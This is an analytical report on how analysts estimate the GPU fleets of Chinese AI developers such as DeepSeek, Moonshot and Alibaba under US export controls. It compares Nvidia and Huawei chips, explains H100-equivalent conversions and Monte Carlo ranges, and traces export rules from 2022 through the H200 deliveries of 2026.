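# Estimating the GPU fleets behind Chinese frontier AI models under US export controls

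## What a GPU fleet is and why it has to be estimated

A GPU fleet is all the AI chips a developer can use, owned or rented, for work ranging from training new models to answering customers' questions. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and AMD first sold graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images on screens, and the design turned out to suit AI. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which GPUs companies may sell to China. Chinese developers disclose little about their chips, so analysts estimate the size and make-up of their fleets from public evidence.

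The models that run on these fleets have users well beyond China. Fortune (2026) reports that at one point in mid-July 2026, the top five models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models from many firms, all came from Chinese companies.

### What the chips do

An AI model is mostly a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and running the model means multiplying tables of those numbers by other tables. An accelerator is a chip that does many of the multiplications and additions this requires at once. GPUs are the most common kind. Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are accelerators but not GPUs.

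A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition on numbers with a fractional part. The Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022, can do about 989 trillion of them per second on 16-bit numbers, so a trillion FLOP takes it about a millisecond. *All About Rooflines* (Austin, Douglas, Frostig and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of a Google DeepMind textbook, gives these figures and adds that an H100 usually reaches only 80–85% of its claimed peak. According to the textbook's introduction, *How to Scale Your Model*, a chip may run at only a tenth of its rated speed when it has to wait for data.

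"16-bit" describes the precision of the arithmetic, meaning how much memory each number takes up. Shorter numbers make the chip faster but typically cause more calculation errors, as the Washington think tank IFP explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, supports precisions as low as 8 bits, and the newer Blackwell generation supports 4. A quoted speed is therefore nearly useless without its precision, so most estimates of Chinese fleets convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) using peak 8-bit speed.

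A chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can multiply them, so its speed also depends on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data. An H100's bandwidth is about 3.35 terabytes per second. A model with 70 billion parameters in 16-bit form fills 140 gigabytes, and *Computing Fundamentals*, an online textbook chapter, calculates that moving all of it once at that rate takes about 0.04 seconds. This has to happen for every token (a word or a piece of one) the model writes. The arithmetic for one token is much quicker. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 140 billion FLOP, which takes about 0.14 milliseconds. A chip serving a single user therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Developers reduce this waiting by processing many requests together, so that one fetch of the parameters serves them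 all. Austin and colleagues calculate that an H100 needs to process about 300 tokens at a time before arithmetic becomes the limit.

A 70-billion-parameter model in this form does not fit in one H100's memory. Developers split large models across chips, which exchange partial results over links called the interconnect. These links are slower than memory. On Google's TPU v5p, the links along each axis of the network carry data about 25 times more slowly than the chip reads its own memory, according to *How to Think About TPUs*, another chapter of the same book. When thousands of chips work on one model, a poor interconnect leaves much of their arithmetic hardware idle.

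How much each of these properties matters depends on the work. Training sets a model's parameters by running huge amounts of text through the model and adjusting them. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained its larger V4 model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. Inference is the use of the finished model. IFP notes that arithmetic speed usually limits training while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, so a chip with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory can be poor for training but good for inference. A training cluster runs at full capacity for weeks or months and then stops or switches to other work, whereas inference continues around the clock and rises and falls with demand.

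### Four different quantities

When people ask how many GPUs a Chinese developer "has", they may mean any of four things. The best-known confusion is over DeepSeek. The company said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, while Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told CNBC that he suspected it had about 50,000 H100s. These counts do not conflict, because the first covers a single training run and the second covers everything the company could use, but Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* presented them as a puzzle.

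The smaller figure is the training-run cluster, the chips used together for one training run of one model. It is the easiest of the four to estimate, because a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on determine how much computation the run needs. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026) estimates that the final runs of five recent Chinese models each used roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs for two to three months. This excludes experiments, failed runs and the chips serving customers at the time.

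The fleet includes all of those. Its size is the best indicator of what a developer can do next, but nobody can derive it from one model, because a company with 2,500 chips and a company with 50,000 could report the same training run.

A developer's fleet also includes the chips it rents, for as long as it uses them, but these appear in someone else's accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database from a research group that tracks AI's inputs, "tracks ownership, not usage" and credits rented chips to the cloud company. If Moonshot rents from Alibaba, this kind of count lists the chips under Alibaba and none under Moonshot. Adding up separate estimates of the two companies' fleets, however, counts the same chips twice. Rented capacity can also change quickly, since a developer can rent several thousand chips for one run and return them afterwards. The chips may also be outside China. According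 to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), renting chips abroad is generally legal under US rules, subject to sanctions screening and limits on end use.

The national stock is the total for the whole country, but estimates differ in which chips they count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the first of two articles in a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, estimates 2.8 million H100e, including about a million in data centres abroad that Chinese customers use remotely. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China exclude smuggled chips, and its smuggling estimate excludes chips rented abroad. Two national figures can therefore differ by a million H100e just because they count different chips. The national stock is also hard to convert into fleets for AI developers, because it includes chips that rank videos, recommend purchases and run surveillance systems.

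### The developers and their silence

Six companies appear repeatedly in the evidence. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business. ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and also rents out computing power. Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, publishes the Ling models. The other three are younger and smaller: DeepSeek, which is backed by the trading firm High-Flyer; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; and MiniMax, which earns most of its money from consumer apps such as the companion chatbot Talkie.

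The companies also get their chips in different ways. Alibaba and ByteDance have run their own data centres for years. DeepSeek owns chips too, and its co-founder Liang Wenfeng has said that it has a cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia GPU, according to Sherwood News. Start-ups can also rent from Chinese cloud providers such as Alibaba and ByteDance, but *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found MiniMax recruiting people to help build its own data centres, DeepSeek advertising a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia, and Moonshot hiring for a mixture of public cloud and its own sites. The postings do not give quantities.

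None of the six has an obvious reason to publish its fleet, and export controls add a reason to keep quiet. Wang guessed that DeepSeek could not talk about its H100s because having them would breach the controls, but Sherwood News found no evidence that DeepSeek had obtained smuggled chips. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino argues that a low figure draws less scrutiny and also makes a laboratory look efficient, so he raises DeepSeek's disclosed training total by half. The adjustment rests on his reading of the incentives, so it is better treated as a sensitivity test than as a finding.

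Developers have been more open about chips they could legally buy. DeepSeek and Moonshot both named the H800, which Nvidia designed to meet the first version of the US rules. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, however, The Daily Upside's *Moonshot, Alibaba Train Spotlight on AI's Affordability* presented it as a model that rivaled the best American ones without using America's top chips. Four months later, Unemployment Labs reported that numerical patterns in the model's published parameters match Blackwell GPUs, which need a US licence for export to China. The patterns don't show where those GPUs were or how Moonshot got access to them, and Moonshot could have rented a cluster abroad.

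The companies on the other side of these deals are no more open. Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the first ChinaTalk article, asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves firms headquartered in China, and none would say.

Governments want estimates of China's GPU fleets because they cannot otherwise tell whether export controls work, or what changing them would do. In December 2025, while US officials were deciding whether to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from chips made in 2026 as China would. It estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would cut that ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. Each of these ratios depends on an estimate of Chinese supply. Researchers use the same supply estimates to judge how far computing power explains the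 gap between Chinese and American models. Even staff at the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2026), treat their data on Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, citing the opacity of the country's computing infrastructure.

### Evidence and ranges

The public evidence comes from many sources produced for other purposes. Developers' training reports give model sizes and token counts, and the published parameters may contain traces of the hardware used. Chip sellers' accounts show revenue from China, and a few developers now publish accounts too, including MiniMax and Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 (China Innovation Watch, *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue*, 2026). US indictments and press investigations describe particular smuggling schemes. Trade records can reveal mismatches. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in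 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (list of studies in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Satellite images help analysts judge the size and power supply of a data centre. Analysts can also estimate how many chips it would take to serve the users that Chinese companies are known to have.

All of these leave large gaps, so estimators give ranges. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI, for example, puts the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

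Many such intervals come from Monte Carlo simulation. The estimator gives each uncertain input a spread of plausible values. A computer then draws one value at random for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle result, or median, is usually the headline figure. The 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results.

Suppose, as an invented example, that between 50 and 150 dealers sold smuggled chips last year, that the average dealer sold between 500 and 1,500, and that all values in each range are equally likely. The first random draw might be 80 dealers and 1,200 chips each, or 96,000 chips in total. The second might be 140 dealers and 600 chips each, or 84,000, and the third 60 dealers and 700 chips each, or 42,000. After enough draws, the median settles near 93,000, and 90% of the results lie between about 42,000 and 179,000.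 Multiplying the two lowest values and the two highest gives a wider range of 25,000 to 225,000, but results that extreme are rare because both inputs have to fall at the same end of their ranges.

That last step assumes the inputs are independent, but a busy year may bring both more dealers and bigger sales per dealer. If the two were perfectly correlated, the interval would widen to about 30,000 to 210,000, even though neither input's range had changed. Epoch AI had a similar problem when it split 2025 into three periods. Sampling each period independently made the year's total look more certain than it was, so its model now applies one shared random shock to all three.

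A simulation also reflects only what its builder includes. Zakaria used 200,000 draws to estimate smuggling in 2025, and the first version gave a median of 240,000 H100e. Then news broke of an alleged scheme by executives of Supermicro, an American server maker, to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Zakaria raised the lower bound to account for it, and the median rose to 312,000.

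## How the A100, H100, H800, H20 and later chips differ

Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market by cutting back existing designs to meet the US export rules of the time. The A800 and H800 match the A100 and H100 in AI arithmetic but have slower interconnects. The H20 has a full-speed interconnect and faster memory than the H100, but only about 15% of its arithmetic throughput. The training capacity of a fleet of 10,000 Hopper GPUs therefore depends heavily on its mix of chips such as the H100, H800 and H20.

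The table compares these chips with the H200, the Blackwell-generation B200 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. Computing speeds are peak values, in trillions of operations per second. The interconnect column gives the speed of a chip's direct links to other accelerators, counting both directions.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
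| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | 0.32 |
| A800 | 312 | 624 | 80 | 2.0 | 400 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 1.0 |
| H800 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | 1.0 |
| H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 0.15 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 1.0 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 180 | 7.7 | 1,800 | 2.3 |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | about 1,500 | 128 | 3.2 | 540 | 0.76 |

Manufacturers and sellers use different conventions, which can throw a comparison off by a factor of two. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the figure in the table, but that speed applies only to sparse models, in which enough parameters are zero for the chip to skip half the work. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board*, a guide for server buyers, gives the H200's speed both ways, and estimators use the lower, "dense" figure. Lenovo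 Press also lists the B200's interconnect at 900 GB/s, apparently no faster than the H100's, but that figure covers one direction and Nvidia's figure for the H100 covers both.

The table's H20 figures come from a press report, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, because an official datasheet is hard to find. A would-be buyer who asked for one on Nvidia's developer forum was referred to the sales team (12150073, *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*). Most of the 910C's figures come from Blablová and Rahman (2025), *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, an Epoch AI newsletter. The 910C's 8-bit speed is an estimate that assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed, as on the Nvidia chips.

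### What slower links cost the A800 and H800

The first export rules, in October 2022, restricted chips that combined fast arithmetic with a fast interconnect, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the interconnect alone. According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, the A800 differs from the A100 only in NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs, which runs at 400 GB/s instead of 600. For the H800, Nvidia cut NVLink from the H100's 900 GB/s to 400 and also reduced 64-bit arithmetic performance, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

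DeepSeek has described in detail how it worked around the H800's links. Its V3 model is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its 671 billion parameters belong to small sub-networks called experts. Each token passes through 8 of 256 experts, plus one that every token uses, so it uses only about 37 billion parameters. Because the experts sit on different GPUs, the GPUs have to send tokens to one another constantly.

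Each of DeepSeek's servers held eight H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the speed of NVLink, which links the GPUs within a server, at 200 GB/s in each direction, of which about 160 GB/s is achievable. For traffic between servers, each GPU had an InfiniBand network card that carried 50 GB/s, or about 40 GB/s in practice.

With NVLink this slow, DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each multiplication across several GPUs, which must then combine their partial results before continuing. DeepSeek also wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets GPUs do arithmetic while tokens are in transit, so they spend less time waiting.

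The company then changed the model itself. It divided the 256 experts into eight groups, put each group on its own server, and limited V3 to choosing each token's eight experts from at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server that holds its chosen experts, and NVLink then passes it to the right GPUs within that server. Without the limit, a token's experts could be spread across all eight servers, and sending it would take twice as long. The limit reduces traffic on the links between servers, which the H800's cut did not affect, so DeepSeek might have wanted it on H100s too.

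The workarounds used some of the H800's computing capacity. During training, up to 20 of each GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, handled communication instead. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future chips have separate hardware for communication. It is hard to say how much faster the same run would have been on H100s, since a developer with H100s might have designed a different model.

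DeepSeek could still use the H800's full 8-bit speed, and it trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic. In tests on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic reduced relative accuracy by less than 0.25%.

The NVLink cut matters less for inference, which depends more on memory, and the H800's memory is as fast as the H100's. For a large model spread over many servers, the slower network between them can matter more than NVLink. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much this network limits V3's speed, assuming each GPU holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. Each token consists of about 7,000 numbers, which the network carries to nine experts at one byte per number and back at two bytes. That comes to about 6 megabytes, which takes 0.12 milliseconds at 50 GB/s. Alternating between two batches doubles the time, and repeating the process for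 V3's 61 layers takes 14.8 milliseconds per token, so no user could receive more than about 67 tokens per second.

An H100's faster NVLink would not raise that limit, because the delay is in InfiniBand. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 Blackwell GPUs by NVLink, would raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second. Both limits are theoretical, but they suggest that Blackwell can serve large models faster partly because its fast links can join more GPUs.

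### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, a database of estimated shipments, converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. Either floating-point or integer arithmetic counts. For the main chips in Chinese fleets, the calculation is:

- A100 and A800: 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.32
- H800: 1,979 ÷ 1,979 = 1.0
- H20: 296 ÷ 1,979 = 0.15
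- B200: 4,500 ÷ 1,979 = 2.27

ChinaTalk uses a factor of about 2.5 for the B200 and attributes it to Epoch AI. That would require a speed of about 4,950 trillion operations per second. The factor fits the later B300 better, because Blablová and Rahman list that chip's 16-bit speed at 2,500 trillion, about 2.5 times the H100's. The choice makes a modest difference, since 100,000 B200s equal 227,000 H100e at a factor of 2.27 and 250,000 at 2.5.

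A more serious fault is that the H100, H800 and H200 all count as exactly 1.0, though a developer choosing between them would not treat them as equal. The H800 has less than half the H100's interconnect speed. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, and 43% more memory bandwidth.

The factors also apply only if each chip can use its 8-bit speed for the work in question. The A100's 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, while V3's training used 8-bit floating-point numbers. To train a model like V3, an A100 would have to use 16-bit arithmetic, at 312 trillion operations per second. That is 16% of an H100's 8-bit speed, half the conversion factor of 0.32. The factor would be right for a run that used 16-bit arithmetic on both chips.

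Comparing chips by their 8-bit speed can understate Blackwell's performance. A B200 can do 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about 4.5 times an H100's 8-bit speed. In December 2025, IFP nevertheless preferred to compare the two generations at 8 bits, because it had seen no evidence that leading developers were using 4-bit arithmetic at scale. It added that Hopper chips get part of the benefit of 4-bit formats, since they can store a model's parameters in 4 bits and calculate in 8.

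### When an H20 beats an H100

The October 2023 rules limited arithmetic speed itself, so Nvidia made the H20, a chip with low arithmetic speed and plenty of memory. How it compares with an H100 depends almost entirely on the task.

The conversion factor of 0.15 H100s per H20 works reasonably well for training. If both chips reach the same share of their peak speed, a job that takes 30 days on 1,000 H100s would take about 200 days on 1,000 H20s. Finishing it in 30 days would take about 6,700 H20s. A cluster that size needs more networking and has more chips that can fail, so 0.15 may slightly overstate what an H20 contributes in practice.

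Now suppose a server with eight GPUs answers users with Qwen-2.5 72B, an older Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters, storing each parameter in 8 bits. To write the next token for everyone, the server must read all 72 GB of parameters. It must also read each user's key-value (KV) cache, where the model keeps its intermediate results for the conversation so far. Zhao and colleagues put this cache at about 328 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens takes up about 2.6 GB.

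With the model loaded, eight H100s have 568 GB left, enough for 216 of these conversations, and eight H20s have 696 GB, enough for 265. Reading all of its memory once takes either server about 24 milliseconds, because the H20's memory is both larger and faster by about a fifth. The H20 server therefore generates 265 tokens in the time the H100 server generates 216, or 23% more. The arithmetic would take the H20s at least 16 milliseconds, which fits within the time they spend reading memory, but with little margin.

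This simple calculation comes close to an estimate published before the H20 went on sale. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, the semiconductor analysts Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) expected the chip to be over 20% faster than the H100 in language-model inference. For inference, an H20 is worth about 1.2 H100s, eight times the value the conversion factor gives it.

The advantage disappears in other kinds of inference. When conversations are short, there is little KV cache to read, and an H20 reaches its arithmetic limit when processing about 37 tokens at a time, compared with about 300 for an H100. Processing a long prompt is also slow on an H20, because the model processes all its tokens together. At peak speed, an 8,000-token prompt for this model takes one H100 about 0.6 seconds and one H20 about 4 seconds. DeepSeek already runs prompt processing and text generation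 on separate groups of GPUs, and a developer with a mixed fleet could do the same, using its H20s for generation.

The H20's performance also depends on the model's design. V3 compresses its KV cache to about 70 kilobytes per token, roughly a fifth of Qwen's, so more conversations fit in memory and the H20's limited computing power becomes a problem sooner. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H20's memory has still made DeepSeek's inference more efficient.

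The conversion turns 100,000 H20s into 15,000 H100e, but on workloads that suit them, those chips could serve as many users as about 120,000 H100s. An H100e total is therefore a poor measure of how many users an H20-heavy fleet can serve.

Newer chips create the same problem worldwide. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, the many-step work that AI agents do, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. However, the manufacturers' own comparisons are not a safe replacement for H100e. Nvidia has marketed Blackwell as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. IFP found that this claim compares 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell with 8-bit arithmetic on the H200, assumes the best case for Blackwell's network and the worst for the H200's, and ignores the difference in price. After correcting for these, IFP estimated that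 the two chips were nearly equal per dollar on many inference tasks, with Blackwell up to five times better on the tasks that suit it best.

### How many Ascends match one Blackwell

According to a transcript that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that about 16,000 Huawei accelerators were equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Other analysts' ratios range from two to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips per Blackwell. Blablová and Rahman equate one B200 with three Ascend 910Cs on peak 16-bit speed.

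Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, tested Liang's four-to-one figure against Nvidia's GB300 and found that it depends on the work:

| Basis of comparison | Ascends per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Peak arithmetic and inference | 3 to 5 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 |

Precision accounts for part of the disagreement. The 910C doesn't support 8-bit floating point, the format DeepSeek trains in, so DeepSeek has had to convert its models to 8-bit integers to run them on it. On a training run like V3's, a 910C would have to use 16 bits, which makes it worth 0.38 of an H100 instead of 0.76. Analysts who quote 16-bit speeds leave out this difference. The newer Ascend 950 series, which Liang mentioned to the investors, supports the 8-bit format.

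Liang's ratio may, however, slightly underrate the Huawei Ascend 950DT for planning inference, because memory mostly limits the speed of text generation. A GB300 does arithmetic about five times as fast as a 950DT but has only about twice the memory and memory bandwidth. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 generates text about as fast as three 950DTs.

Software widens the gap further, especially in training. Nvidia's CUDA, the software that developers use to program its GPUs, is twelve years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Blablová and Rahman report that developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code. Many Chinese teams use Ascends for inference and save their Nvidia GPUs for large training runs.

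DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, compared with the 76% expected from the chips' peak speeds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also cites the 60% result. Blablová and Rahman take it as a share of the H100's peak, which would mean that the 910C reached about 80% of its own peak. But they also cite benchmarks in which the H100 reached only 700 to 750 trillion operations per second, below its peak of 989 trillion. If DeepSeek was comparing measured speeds, the 910C reached 420 to 450 trillion, or at most 60% of its peak. Better software could then improve its performance much more.

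Cunningham's training ratio is the least certain of the three because it comes from a model of the hardware rather than from running the same training job on both systems. Huawei has reported about 30% utilisation on large Ascend training runs, and Cunningham allows for further losses from communication delays, failures and restarts. Better software could reduce all of these losses.

The choice of ratio changes a fleet estimate considerably. If Liang's 16,000 accelerators were all 910Cs, they would equal about 12,000 H100e by peak speed. Their training capacity would be only 4,000 to 5,000 H100e, assuming that eight to ten Ascends match one GB300 and that one GB300 equals 2.5 H100e.

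## Export rules and what Chinese developers could buy at each date

Chinese developers could freely buy the A100 until August 2022, the A800 and H800 until October 2023, and the H20 until April 2025. Since then they have needed a US licence for any Nvidia chip of that class, and China has added its own import limits. Until November 2026, however, US rules generally let Chinese companies rent any Nvidia chip in a data centre abroad.

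The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. Most set numerical limits, and Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just below them. BIS publishes its rules in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, but that record alone is not enough to date a purchase, because the government has several times told chipmakers to stop selling before a rule took effect or without publishing one.

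### October 2022: speed and interconnect together

In late August 2022, US officials wrote to Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. BIS turned the restriction into a rule on 7 October. A chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

- its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, came to 4,800 or more
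- its links to other chips carried 600 GB/s or more, counting both directions

The A100 only just met both thresholds. Its 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second give a score of 4,992, and its interconnect runs at exactly 600 GB/s. The H100 far exceeded them, with a score of about 15,800 and an interconnect of 900 GB/s. BIS's default was to refuse export licences for China, so in effect neither chip was on sale there.

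The A800, on sale from November 2022, and the H800, on sale by March 2023, fell outside the rule because their 400 GB/s links were below the second limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the agency's 2022 approach as "calibrated" and says it tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade. In practice, Chinese buyers could legally order the H800, which matched the H100's speed at AI arithmetic, for about seven months.

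A model's release date is a poor guide to which export rule applied when its developer bought the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and released it in December 2024, more than a year after sales of that chip to China had ended.

### October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

The next rule, which BIS released on 17 October 2023, dropped the interconnect test. It kept the speed calculation and named it total processing performance (TPP):

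TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length

If a chip handles several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. On most AI chips, halving the bit length doubles the speed, so the TPP is the same at either length. The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations or 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and both give a TPP of 2,368. Dividing that by the H100's TPP of 15,832 converts an H20 into 0.15 H100-equivalents, the same as the ratio of the two chips' 8-bit speeds.

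A limit on TPP alone would have had an obvious hole, since a buyer could replace one fast chip with several small ones that each stayed under it. BIS therefore added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

BIS used the two measures to sort chips intended for data centres into two tiers. The upper tier, for which BIS presumed it would refuse a licence for China, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covered other chips with either a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A seller could export a lower-tier chip to China only after notifying BIS and giving it time to object.

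| Chip | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Interconnect (GB/s) | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence needed | Upper tier |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | Free to sell | Upper tier |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence needed | Upper tier |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | 400 | Free to sell | Upper tier |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Free to sell | Free to sell |

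The A800 and H800 became restricted at once because slow chip-to-chip links no longer kept a chip outside the rules. Slightly reducing the A800's performance would not have avoided the restrictions. With a TPP just below 4,800 and the same die area, its performance density would have been 5.8, which is still in the lower restricted tier.

The H20's TPP is 1.3% below 2,400, and at its density of 2.9, reaching that threshold would have put it in the lower tier. A chip that fast could stay out of the tier only if its density were below 1.6. At a TPP of 2,400, that takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, well beyond what chipmakers can print as a single piece. Because of the density limit of 3.2, a chip with the H20's TPP would also have needed notification if it were smaller than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia met both limits by taking a full-sized Hopper chip and disabling most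 of its arithmetic capacity. It could keep the memory and interconnect fast because the rule did not limit them.

The new limits were due to take effect in mid-November 2023, but Nvidia told investors that the government had brought the date forward to 23 October for its fastest chips. Orders for A800s and H800s that had not shipped by then needed licences. The H20 did not reach volume production until the second quarter of 2024, so for about half a year Chinese buyers could not order and receive any Nvidia chip of this class without a licence.

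The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued two more large rules in this period, but neither changed what Nvidia could sell in China. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued that December, restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers need for their own accelerators. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in January and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips across most of the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

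### 2025: the H20 stops, restarts and loses its buyers

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed this to investors the following week and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. The requirement, the first to restrict the properties that make a chip good at inference, covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth.

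BIS did not publish the new limit in a rule. Reuters later reported it as 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, about a third of the H20's. The article was about the RTX Pro 6000D, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed to run at 1,398 GB/s, with ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM.

The ban on the H20 lasted about three months. In July, Nvidia said the US government had assured it that licences would be granted, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give that government 15% of their revenue from these sales in China. But China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials pressed companies to avoid the chip. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D as well. Nvidia told investors that its H20 sales that autumn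 were insignificant.

Nearly all the legally imported H20s in Chinese fleets arrived before the April letter, so an estimate that assumes US approval started a new supply would be wrong for the second half of 2025.

### Were the H200s delivered?

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) implemented the change on 15 January. H200 exports still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

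The H200 passes both tests easily, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X passes more narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200 fails both, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 7,700 GB/s. Other conditions limit the quantity sellers can ship. For each product, for instance, they can send China at most half the computing power they ship to American customers.

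The US approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China, against requests for 3.4 million, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and covered Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

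Hardly any of these H200s had arrived by mid-July 2026. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, quotes Kessler describing a "very small quantity" that had reached the mainland and Hong Kong.

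The first sizeable deliveries came a few weeks later. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, and a few other companies expected similar shipments, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). These 20,000 chips are about 2% of the number the United States had approved.

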